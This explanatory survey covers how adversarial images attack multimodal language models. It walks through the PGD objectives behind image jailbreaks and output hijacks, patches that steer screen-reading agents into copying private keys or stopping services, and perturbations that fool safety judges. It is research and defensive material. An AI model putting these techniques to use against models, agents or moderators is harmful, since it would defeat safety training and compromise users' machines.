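# Vision encoders as an attack surface in multimodal language models

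## How a multimodal model takes in an image

A multimodal language model accepts other kinds of input besides text, most often images. It can describe a photograph, read a scanned form or answer questions about a chart. A language model works on a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), while a photograph is a grid of colour values, so most designs include a vision encoder, a neural network that turns an image into vectors the language model can use. Whoever supplies the image has some control over those vectors, which makes the encoder part of the model's attack surface, the places where an outsider's input can enter and change what the model does.

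Most published attacks on multimodal models use the image input. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 peer-reviewed works on attacks and vulnerabilities, and 58 of them involve images or video.

### From pixels to image tokens

The LLaVA family of open models appears in many of these studies, and its design is simple enough to follow from end to end. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA-1.5 from a publicly available vision encoder called CLIP, a small network called the projector, and an open chat model called Vicuna.

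Suppose a user uploads a photograph. Software first makes it square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the image is now 338,688 numbers. The encoder divides the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in all, each holding 588 of the numbers. Each of the encoder's 24 layers then combines information from the other patches into each patch, so the final vector for a patch showing a dog's ear also depends on the rest of the dog and the lawn behind it.

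The encoder's vectors do not yet fit the language model, which expects vectors of a different length. The projector, which in LLaVA-1.5 is a network of two layers, converts each of the 576 vectors into one of the right length. The results are the image tokens. Software then places them in a row with the vectors for the user's words. In notation close to that of *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024), with I for the image, f for the encoder, A for the projector and T for the word vectors:

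E = f(I), V = A(E), X = [V ; T]

The language model generates its answer from X, one token at a time, and has no other access to the picture. The vector for a word always comes from a fixed table with one row per vocabulary entry, whereas an image token is computed and can take values that match no word.

Image resolution and token count vary between models. LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA, splits a high-resolution picture into several 336-pixel views and encodes each separately, which gives up to 2,880 image tokens in the set-up of *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). InternVL3.5 takes in 448 by 448 pixels and merges each block of four neighbouring tokens into one, leaving 256, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). These details matter to an attacker because pixel changes computed for one scheme will be rescaled and split differently under another.

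### Contrastive training

CLIP's vectors are useful to a language model because CLIP learned them from captions. As *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) explains, its developers trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million images paired with their texts. Each encoder produces one embedding (a vector that stands for its input) per image or caption. The training compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors x and y and ignores their lengths:

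cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. In each step of contrastive training, the two encoders process a batch of N images and their N captions. The update raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched pairs. CLIP's batches held 32,768 true pairs, which gave slightly more than a billion mismatched pairs per step. After enough training, a photograph of a dog has an embedding close to that of the words "a photo of a dog" and to those of other dog photographs.

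CLIP's loss (the number that training drives down) treats each image as a multiple-choice question with every caption in the batch as an option, and then does the same for each caption. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced this with a separate yes-or-no question for each pair. Their encoder, SigLIP, has the following loss for one pair, where z is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a wrong one, t and b are two numbers learned during training, and σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

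−log σ( z · (t · cos(x, y) + b) )

The change means training takes less compute, because no pair's loss depends on the rest of the batch. Zhai and colleagues trained a SigLIP model in five days on 32 of Google's chips, while CLIP took roughly ten days on 256 cores of an older generation.

Both losses compare images with captions, but neither compares an image with a slightly altered copy of itself, so nothing in the training keeps the embedding stable when a few pixel values change. Robust training, covered in a later section, adds a term for this comparison.

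### Why so many models share an encoder

Attaching a finished encoder to a language model takes much less computation than training an encoder on hundreds of millions of image–text pairs. Training LLaVA-1.5 took about 26 hours on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Liu and colleagues first trained the projector on 558,000 image–text pairs, then trained the projector and the language model together on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. They left the encoder's published weights unchanged.

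Larger developers also build on public encoders. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team at Alibaba started from the public weights of SigLIP-2, SigLIP's successor, and trained the encoder further, first alone and then together with the language model on more than two trillion tokens of data. The team also published the finished model's weights, so an attacker can download the exact encoder of either LLaVA-1.5 or Qwen3-VL. An attacker who computes an image on the public CLIP is working with the same encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses, whereas Qwen3-VL's encoder is a retrained version of the public SigLIP-2. Jain and colleagues count this reuse among the basic weaknesses of multimodal models, since an image built to fool a public encoder may also fool models that contain it. How often it does so in practice depends heavily on the kind of attack.

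### Designs that differ

Some models turn the image into a sequence of discrete tokens, much like text. Meta's Chameleon converts a 512-by-512 image into 1,024 tokens, each chosen from a codebook of 8,192 entries, according to *MoMa* (2024), which builds on Chameleon. The tokenizer computes a vector for each region of the image, finds the nearest codebook entry and passes on only that entry's number. *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?* (2026) lists several more recent models of this kind, including Emu3 and UniAR.

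Some models that represent images as discrete tokens still use a vision encoder. *LongCat-Next* (Meituan, 2026) takes the features of an existing encoder trained on images and language and rounds them off in eight passes. The first pass picks the nearest entry from a codebook of 16,384, the second picks an entry to approximate the remaining error, and so on. The stated reason for reusing an encoder is again the cost of training a new one.

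Rounding to the nearest entry makes an attack harder to compute. A slight change to the pixels usually leaves the chosen entry the same but sometimes switches it abruptly, so the attacker cannot follow a smooth slope from pixels to output. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) worked around this in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*. They replaced the rounding step with a continuous approximation while they computed their images, and the images worked on Chameleon.

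Another group of designs keeps the continuous vectors but adds them at several depths of the language model. DeepStack, the original version, adds a higher-resolution view of the image at four successive layers. Qwen3-VL takes features from three intermediate levels of its encoder, passes each set through a separate projector and adds the results to the first three layers of the language model. The encoder's final features still enter at the language model's input.

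In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested which of these entrances decides the answer. They gave the entrances different versions of one photograph, with a single object changed from red to blue. In DeepStack, 63% of answers about the object's colour changed when only the later entrances received the blue version, against 5% when only the main entrance did. In two sizes of Qwen3-VL, by contrast, 65–74% of answers changed when only the main entrance received it, and none changed when only the later ones did. The later entrances can still affect Qwen3-VL's answers. When the researchers showed the 32-billion-parameter model a pattern of stripes and gave the later entrances a conflicting orientation, 20% of answers switched. When they also mildly blurred the image at the main entrance, 81% switched.

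An attacker who controls only the picture cannot control each entry point separately, because they all draw on the same pixels. However, the experiment suggests that an attack aimed only at the encoder's final output would leave part of the signal uncontrolled, and that how much that part matters varies between models with similar specifications.

### Perturbations and budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, computed to alter a model's behaviour. If x is the original image and δ the change, the model receives x + δ. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers give budgets as fractions of 255. A pixel value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128 with a budget of 8/255, or from 104 to 136 with a budget of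 16/255.

The budget only roughly approximates what a person would notice, because it limits the change to each value separately and ignores the pattern the changes form. Not every attacker needs a budget. A user who wants to break a chatbot's safety training in their own session can upload an image that looks like static, but someone who plants an image for another person's assistant to read has more reason to make it look ordinary.

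Such small changes can matter because there are so many of them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) illustrates this with a weighted sum of n pixel values. If the weights have an average size of m, and the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε · m · n. The limit ε stays fixed while n grows with the size of the image. A LLaVA image has 338,688 values. If they are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and every weight has a size of 0.01, a coordinated change of 8/255 moves the sum by about 106. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving it by about 0.2. The paper argues that real encoders, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them for the same thing to happen. In its demonstration, a perturbation too faint to see changed the label that an image classifier gave to a photograph.

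### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent is the standard way to compute a perturbation. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established it as a benchmark for image classifiers.

1. Run the image through the model and compute a loss, here a number that measures how far the output is from what the attacker wants.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels. For each of the 338,688 values, it gives the direction of change that would bring the output closer to the attacker's goal.
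3. Move every value a small step in that direction.
4. Pull back any value that has left the budget. This is the projection. At 8/255, a pixel that began at 120 and has reached 130 goes back to 128.
5. Repeat until the loss stops improving.

For a multimodal model, the loss often measures how improbable a chosen text is, given the image and the user's words. A targeted attack makes a text of the attacker's choice more probable, while an untargeted attack makes the correct answer less probable. In both cases, the gradient must pass back from the output through the language model, the projector and the encoder to the pixels. Other attacks use a loss on the encoder's embeddings and need no language model.

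Mądry and colleagues ran the procedure from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, and the final losses were nearly the same every time. They conjectured that no other attack that used only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from classifiers of very small images, so it applies to multimodal models only by analogy.

### What the attacker can inspect

Step 2 requires the model's weights. An attacker who has them can compute gradients, which is called white-box access. An attacker without weights or gradients has black-box access, as is usual for a commercial model behind an interface. Black-box attackers have two main options. They can send many queries and adjust the image according to the answers, or they can compute the image on an open model, called the surrogate, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the model they cannot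 inspect. Of the 65 works in the survey by Jain and colleagues, 36 assume black-box access, 16 assume white-box access, four assume partial knowledge, and nine mix several levels.

Not everyone uses the terms this way. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) applies "black-box" to an attacker who has the model's weights and gradients but does not know that the operator randomly transforms each image before the model receives it. This is more usually called a white-box attack on a model with an undisclosed defence. Such an attacker is considerably easier to defend against than one who also knows about the defence.

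### Refusal training, and why pixels give more freedom than words

After pretraining, a language model continues text in the style of the internet and has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add that tendency later. In instruction tuning, they train the model on requests paired with suitable answers, which can include polite refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model towards answers that score well. In a LLaVA-type model, most of this training uses text and happens before the model has processed any images. Liu and colleagues describe visual training data made up of questions about images, reading of text in images and general conversation, and mention no examples of refusing a harmful request that comes with an image. The combined model still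 refuses many such requests, so the tendency carries over to some extent. But the model learned it from sequences of word vectors, and an attacker's image puts 576 vectors of a quite different kind before the request.

Choosing those vectors is easier than choosing words. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) compares the number of possible image and text inputs for MiniGPT-4, an open model in which an image occupies 32 tokens. There are about 10^362,507 possible 224-by-224 images, while 32 words from a vocabulary of ten thousand allow 10^128 combinations. Nearly all of those images are noise, but more than 10^228,000 of them are within 16/255 of one particular photograph.

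Pixels vary almost continuously, which matters more to an attacker than how many there are. An attacker can change every pixel slightly by following the gradient. No word lies 3% of the way from "cat" to "dog", so text attacks have to swap whole tokens and test the result. When Qi and colleagues ran both kinds of attack with the same objective and the same number of tokens, the text search took roughly 12 times as much computation.

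In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested two existing text attacks. The better one made GPT-2, a model without safety training, produce toxic output in up to 84% of cases, and Vicuna in at most 8%. Vicuna's low figure reflects the weakness of the search methods of the time more than any robustness from its training, because the attacks also failed in test cases where Carlini and colleagues knew that a successful adversarial text existed. Attacks through images on comparable models succeeded easily.

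Text attacks improved soon afterwards and still work, but image attacks need less computation and are more convenient. This advantage seems to persist in models that turn pictures into discrete tokens, at least once the attacker has an approximation to the rounding step. On Chameleon, Rando and colleagues found that their image attacks outperformed text attacks with the same objective while using a third of the computation.

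## What an attacking image can change: perception, output or refusal

An attacker may use an image to make a chatbot mistake a dog for a panda, to make someone else's assistant send an email, or to get an answer that safety training would normally prevent. Papers report all of these as "attack success", but a high success rate for one goal is weak evidence that an attack can achieve the others.

In the survey by Jain and colleagues, 20 of the 65 works aim to make a model's answers wrong, 21 to defeat its safety training, 14 to control its behaviour and 11 to corrupt its training data, with one work counted twice. Leaving aside training data, the goals correspond roughly to three kinds of attack:

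- A misperception attack is an image that makes the model report content that is not there. Checking for success means comparing the answer with the picture.
- An output hijack is an image that makes the model produce text or actions chosen by the attacker. Here the comparison is with the attacker's target, and what the picture shows is irrelevant.
- An image jailbreak is an image that makes the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. This takes two runs, one with the attacking image and one with an ordinary image, and a judgement about whether the answer really gives the help requested.

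### Hard cases

If a model captions a perturbed photograph of a dog "a panda", the image may have changed the model's perception or hijacked its output. Further questions about the same image can distinguish the two. If the model also describes the animal as black and white but still answers an unrelated arithmetic question correctly, the image has changed its perception. If it answers the arithmetic question with "a panda" too, the image has hijacked its output.

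An attack that gets a banned picture past a moderation model is harder to classify, because the model has failed to report something that is there. This is misperception if the model reports a harmless scene instead, and an output hijack if the image only forces the verdict "safe". Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, ran an experiment that helps to separate the two. They computed perturbations that made a model more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about a harmless scene. When they then asked whether the picture contained harmful content, the model became less likely to answer "Yes". An image that only forced the word "Yes" would have had the opposite effect, so misperception is the better description. Although banned content gets through in both cases, neither is a jailbreak, because nobody has made a request that the model should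 refuse.

An image that makes an agent click the attacker's link is an output hijack, because the attacker chose the action. The agent may still have clicked because it misperceived the screen. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) describes an attack that adds decoy icons to screenshots. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked to keep an accessibility checker running and clicked outside the correct element. The test counts any such miss as a successful attack, which is easier to achieve than making the agent open a particular link.

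A model's answer to a harmful request accompanied by an image counts as a jailbreak only if the model would have refused without the image. Some models comply with harmful requests often enough when shown an ordinary photograph that this distinction matters a great deal. The model must also genuinely comply. Carlini and colleagues counted an output as toxic if it contained a chosen word, but found while testing text attacks that this rule could mislead. In one case, Vicuna produced an insult, added "I'm kidding, of course" and went back to offering help.

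### One objective for many goals

Most of the early attacks are targeted attacks that make a chosen text as probable as possible. With q for the user's words and y₁ … yₗ for the tokens of the target text, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ of the image x that maximises

Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x + δ, q, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁), within the budget ε

Each term is the log-probability of one target token, given the image, the user's words and the target tokens before it. Because the attacker already knows the earlier tokens, they can score the whole target in a single pass through the model. When the model samples its output, it is less likely to produce a long target in full. If each of 52 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the complete text appears only 59% of the time.

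The type of attack depends on the target the attacker chooses. If the target is a false caption, the result is a misperception attack, although many misperception attacks skip the language model and match embeddings instead. If the target is a fixed sentence or a command, the result is an output hijack. For a jailbreak, the attacker usually targets only the opening of a compliant answer and relies on the model to continue complying. To make one image work with many requests, the attacker sums the objective over a large set of requests q.

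### The experiments of 2023

Three papers from 2023 showed that this works on open models when the attacker has the weights. The models they tested are now obsolete, but later work still uses the same objective and largely the same experimental designs.

Carlini and colleagues started from random images and maximised the probability that the answer would begin with a chosen toxic phrase. They attacked LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4, and every attack succeeded. By the definitions above, these were mainly output hijacks, because success meant producing the attacker's words. A few examples went further. One model began to give advice on getting away with murder, which it had declined to do without the image. The researchers did not tightly limit how much an image could change, but they measured how far each one had moved from its starting point. LLaVA needed the smallest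 change. They call it ten times more vulnerable than the others, though the average distances they report differ by a factor of about three to five.

Qi and colleagues wanted a universal image that would work with requests it was not computed for. They computed it without any accompanying request, using as target outputs 66 derogatory sentences about one gender, one race and humanity in general. They then paired the image with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten answers to each from MiniGPT-4, and read the answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers that complied.

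| Image | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Harm to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Perturbed, 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| No budget | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |

The 66 sentences contained no disinformation and no instructions for crimes, yet compliance rose in those categories too. A few examples of harmful text seem to have been enough to shift the model's general behaviour. Qi and colleagues compare the effect to prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a model to a task by optimising its input rather than its weights. However, MiniGPT-4 already answered about half of the requests in two categories, so the smaller perturbation raised compliance by only ten percentage points for disinformation. A LLaVA model built on the more carefully trained LLaMA-2-Chat gives a cleaner comparison. On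 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its share of toxic outputs rose from 9.2% to 52.3%.

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, gave one model several different goals, which makes theirs the most useful of the three papers for comparing kinds of attack. The model was again LLaVA with LLaMA-2-Chat. They computed separate images to make it

- output a fixed sentence directing the user to a malicious website, whatever the request;
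- repeat the user's words inside a command that would email them to the attacker;
- comply with harmful requests;
- answer as though the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome.

They had no list of target answers for the last goal, so they gave the model a written instruction to believe the false fact and recorded the probabilities it assigned to each output token. They then computed an image that reproduced those probabilities without the instruction. The results below are for requests not used to compute the images.

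| Image | Fixed sentence | Email the user's words | Jailbreak | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| No budget | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |

With pixel changes limited to 8/255, an attacker could almost always make the model output a chosen sentence but almost never make it answer as if a false fact were true. The false-fact test had only 20 questions, so each answer counts for 5%. Jailbreaks succeeded less often when the limit on pixel changes was removed. Bailey and colleagues suspect that the image then fits the target opening, "Sure, here is", so closely that the model produces those words but doesn't go on to answer.

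They also ran a text attack with the same goals, appending any 32 tokens to each request. Its success rate was 82% for jailbreaks but only 13.5% for the fixed sentence and 0% for the email command. Image attacks were therefore modestly better than text at breaking refusals, except that the unlimited image did worse, and they were far better at controlling the exact output.

Attacks also differ in whether they work on models the attacker cannot inspect. Bailey and colleagues found that images computed on LLaVA to make it output a fixed sentence never worked on BLIP-2, another open model, and images computed on BLIP-2 never worked on LLaVA. They point out that the attacks known to transfer changed what an image appears to show, whereas theirs hid instructions in it. Misperception attacks now work on commercial models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial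 Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and three versions of GPT-5.6. This result does not show whether jailbreaks also transfer.

Later work on open models has mostly made control over the output more exact. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, forced four models to output specified sentences word for word in 90.25% of attempts. They report that ordinary projected gradient descent failed at this on LLaVA and that they needed a different optimiser. Bailey and colleagues, however, had used the ordinary method on a LLaVA model with near-perfect results. The difference may come from how each group set up the search.

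The same team computed jailbreak images with a budget of 4/255. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, success rates were between 88% and almost 100%. With unaltered images, three of the models complied with fewer than 2% of the requests, but LLaVA complied with 43%. LLaVA's baseline in the study by Bailey and colleagues was 4% on requests from the same set. The two studies judged answers differently and may have used different versions of LLaVA, so an attack success rate is best read alongside the baseline from the same study.

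### Who supplies the image

Carlini and colleagues distinguish attacks by a user, who wants the model to do something its developer has forbidden, from attacks by a third party, who plants material that an honest user's assistant will read.

The malicious user has the easier job because they know the exact request, control the entire image and can try again after a failure. They want a jailbreak, and its immediate result is text. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) note in *MIP against Agent* that it is unclear how much such text adds to the risks from information already on the internet.

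A third party usually wants to hijack the model's output or cause a misperception. They do not know what the user will ask, and their picture may be a small part of what the model receives. In patch experiments by Bailey and colleagues, a square that covered 7% of the image and stayed in the same position produced the fixed sentence in 95% of cases. When the position varied at random, the square had to cover 51% of the image to do about as well.

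A third party can reach many people with one image. Aichberger and colleagues calculate that if agents had hundreds of millions of users, an overall success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of machines.

### Agents that read the screen

A computer-using agent is a multimodal model that can operate a browser or desktop. At each step, software takes a screenshot, often numbers the buttons and links in it, and passes it to the model along with the user's task. The model writes the next action as text, which a parser converts into a click, a keystroke or a command. Anyone who can get a picture onto the screen can therefore try to influence what the agent does.

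Aichberger and colleagues attacked agents built on Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision models in a simulated Windows environment. Their perturbed image patch filled about a seventh of the screen, either as part of the desktop background or as a picture in a social media post. They designed it to make the model write a short program that would either exhaust the computer's memory or open a pornographic website.

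A patch computed for one request and one screenshot always worked on that pair and often worked with other requests, but it never worked on a different screenshot. The researchers then computed patches over 12 requests and 12 screenshots. On new requests and screenshots, these patches worked every time when the model always chose its most probable token, and 75–90% of the time when it sampled from its full probability distribution. They also worked, less reliably, when the agent used different software to number the screen elements and when it came across the post several steps into an ordinary task.

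The patches failed on models that were not used to compute them. Even a patch computed jointly on three Llama 3.2 models failed on a fourth from the same family. In all these tests, a patch counted as successful only if the model wrote the malicious program exactly.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, measured the attack's effects on the computer as well as on the model's output. They placed patches on web pages they controlled and gave agents harmless tasks that led to those pages. The attacker's goals included copying a private key, altering a configuration file and stopping a service. Across 600 cases with five open models, the model produced the target text in 84.5%, the parser recognised the intended action in 47.0%, and the computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted in 20.3%.

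Results differed greatly among the five models. Qwen3.5-4B carried out the attack in 55.8% of its cases. UI-TARS-1.5-7B produced the target text in every case but never caused the intended damage, because it misclicked or drifted away from the task. The researchers attribute some of the failures to rendering, cropping and compression of the web page, which alter the pixels. The patch worked in 11 of 12 trials at its intended position and in none of the 96 trials where they moved it elsewhere. In one successful run, the agent opened a terminal, copied a file for the attacker and then returned to the installation task its user had requested, so the user might have noticed nothing.

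*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher success rates than these for agent hijacking with a different goal. The attacker controls a single picture on a web page, such as a product photograph, and wants the agent to choose that item. An attack counted as successful only if the browser carried out the action. Across 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a test site, the method succeeded in 91.9% of cases on average, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier attack.

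Much of the difference comes from how agents refer to things on a page. A model may write "Click [21]", where 21 is the number the software has given to a product in that view. When the page reloads with the products in another order, 21 can refer to a different item. Earlier attacks aimed at a fixed output, so they often selected the wrong item. Han and colleagues optimized their images over many rearrangements of the page, each time targeting the number the attacker's item had in that arrangement. They also concentrated the objective on the few tokens the parser uses and ignored the surrounding explanation.

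The goal is probably also easier, because the user has already asked the agent to choose a product and the image only has to influence that choice, whereas a terminal command has nothing to do with the task. The attacker still needs the weights of an open model and the agent's code in advance. Han and colleagues report that the images also worked on models that were not used to compute them, which Aichberger and colleagues did not achieve with their exact programs.

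Attacks that place readable instructions on the page can also work on agents they weren't optimised against. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), pages optimised against an agent based on Qwen3-VL-8B compromised agents based on two other models in 84–95% of cases, averaged over several defences. The test used selected attack pages, which succeeded almost every time on the original model, so the rate for an arbitrary page would be lower.

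Defences have so far involved trade-offs. An existing detector, adapted to the attack in the same work, reduced compromises to zero but raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups in one agent set-up and 77% in another. Han and colleagues found that defences adapted to their attack reduced its success only when they also made the agent substantially worse at its ordinary work.

### Images submitted to a judge

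Developers and platforms also use multimodal models as judges to score images for quality or check them against a safety policy. The attacker here is whoever submits the image. They may want to rank higher on a leaderboard of image generators or get a moderation system to approve a banned picture.

Wang, Pang and colleagues first adapted existing misperception attacks to change the quality scores that models give images, but the attacks moved the average score by less than two points out of 100 across two open models and six scoring methods. A perturbation that changes how a model describes a picture does not necessarily change the score. The attacks also lacked a good target, since nobody has a picture that would deserve full marks, so the researchers used the original image with its caption written across it.

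Their own method combines two objectives. One makes the model answer "Yes" to a series of questions about the content the attacker wants it to find. The other moves the model's internal activations towards those that high-scoring images produce. They applied the method to 750 unsafe images with a budget of 8/255 and had Qwen2.5-VL-7B score the images' safety. The average score rose from 28 to 83 with a short scoring prompt and from 11 to 55 with a detailed safety policy. On LLaVA-1.5-7B the averages rose by only two and six points respectively, but that model was already a poor moderator without the attack, giving the unaltered unsafe images averages of 78 and 71.

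The perturbations also worked on two models trained specifically to judge safety, raising the average score from 27 to 61 on one and from 35 to 62 on the other. Each moderator was fine-tuned from an open model, and the researchers had computed the images on a model from the same family. A moderator built from a public model may therefore share that model's weaknesses.

The evidence that the attack works on commercial judges is much weaker. When GPT-5 scored the quality of images computed on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average gains under the three scoring methods were 0.02, 0.2 and 0.7 points on a 100-point scale. The paper presents this as successful transfer, but the effect is negligible.

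## Features inside the vision encoder, and the case of written words

To explain an attack, researchers look inside the vision encoder for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents in its activations (the numbers it computes between pixels and output). A feature might be fur, a watery background or the presence of writing. If researchers can identify the feature an attack relies on, a defender may be able to switch it off. This works fairly well, at least in CLIP itself, against typographic attacks, in which written words in a picture make the encoder misidentify what the picture shows.

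### Neurons, attention heads, directions and SAE features

CLIP's encoder keeps one vector for each patch and an extra vector, the class token, which collects information from all the patches. CLIP derives the image's embedding from the final class token, whereas LLaVA-1.5 passes the patch vectors to its language model. Each layer first moves information between the vectors through attention, then transforms each vector separately with a small network called an MLP. Researchers describe what happens in these steps using four different units.

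The simplest unit to examine inside a vision encoder is the neuron, a single number in one of the network's layers. Anyone can look up the images that make a neuron most active, but these images often have little in common, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

An attention head is one of several parts of an attention step that work in parallel. A small CLIP encoder has 144 heads, 12 in each layer. For the class token, a head computes

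o = Σₜ aₜ vₜ

where vₜ is a vector computed from token t, and the weights aₜ add up to 1. The network multiplies the result by a matrix and adds it to the class token. The weights show which patches the head draws on, and the vectors show what it takes from them.

A direction is a combination of neurons. If x is an activation vector and u is a vector of length 1, the dot product u · x measures how strongly x points along u. One way to find a useful direction is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label such as "contains writing" from the activations alone.

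Features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are also directions, but researchers do not have to choose the labels in advance. The method assumes that a layer can store more properties than it has neurons, as long as few of them are present at once, by giving them directions that overlap slightly. This kind of storage is called superposition. An SAE is a separate network that tries to recover the stored properties. It rewrites an activation vector x as a much longer list f of feature activations, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

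f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices W and the vectors b are learned, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second adds up the feature activations, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the K largest activations. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), Joseph, Suresh and colleagues trained SAEs with 49,152 features each on a CLIP encoder whose vectors have 768 entries.

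Researchers name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most. Feature activations are less sparse in images than in text. Joseph and colleagues found that a typical image patch activated 300 to 700 features, compared with an average of 20 to 50 for a token in the language model GPT-2.

### Evidence that a feature causes behaviour

A feature can be active whenever an image contains writing and still have no influence on the output. Probes are especially easy to over-interpret. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to distinguish ordinary photographs from ones they had overlaid with a word. It separated the two sets perfectly but classified many ordinary photographs containing real writing as free of text. The probe had apparently learned to detect some trace of the overlaying process.

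Stronger evidence comes from changing a feature and observing the output. In steering, researchers set a feature to a high value. Joseph and colleagues steered 12,000 SAE features in CLIP's last layer and recorded how the model's probabilities shifted over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. About 11% of the features had a strong and concentrated effect, and around 100 moved all the probability to a single word. With one of these features set high, CLIP's output was "dragon" for any image. In a comparison on a quarter of the features and a quarter of the neurons, SAE features gave control over about 550 words and neurons over about 50. The share of steerable units was similar in both, so the advantage comes mostly from the SAE having 64 times as many units.

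Steering shows what a feature can do at values that may never occur naturally. Ablation, which sets the feature to zero, is a better test of what it does on a given image. Removing almost any part of a network changes the output, so a convincing experiment also removes the same number of randomly chosen parts as a control and checks that unrelated abilities remain intact.

Joseph and colleagues compared removing SAE features with removing neurons on photographs of celebrities, where hair colour misleads CLIP about gender. Removing SAE features for blond hair raised accuracy in the worst-classified group from 77.8% to 81.1% in the best layers. Removing neurons selected in the same way left it at 77.8%. The SAE features were apparently specific enough to remove information about hair colour without damaging much else.

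### Patterns that people cannot see

Adversarial perturbations raise the possibility that some of the features a model relies on have no name. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that image classifiers use patterns that really do predict the correct label but that people cannot see. They define a feature broadly, as any function f that assigns a number to an image. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average:

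E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation δ that the budget allows:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps a classifier label ordinary photographs, but an attacker can reverse it with a small change to the pixels. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy on unaltered photographs, so it doesn't favor fur or ears over an equally predictive texture that people can't see.

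In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new classifier only on deliberately mislabelled pictures. For each picture, they chose another class at random, added a small perturbation that made an existing classifier assign the picture to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture of a dog might look unchanged but have the label "cat". The new classifier did well when tested on ordinary photographs with correct labels. Since what a person could see in the training pictures didn't match the labels, the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the labelled classes.

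This would also help explain why perturbations transfer between models. Two models trained separately on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses them in one model may also reverse them in the other.

The explanation does not cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that contain no such useful patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that the cause is overlap between stored features. People can also detect the patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical analysis of the debate, cites an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image and did well above chance for most of the images.

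Perturbations may well act through both named features and invisible patterns, at different depths of the network. If a perturbed image of a dog has the embedding of a panda, the last layers presumably contain much of what they would contain for a real panda, and an SAE might show an active "panda" feature. The pixel pattern that produced this state can still be unrecognisable to people.

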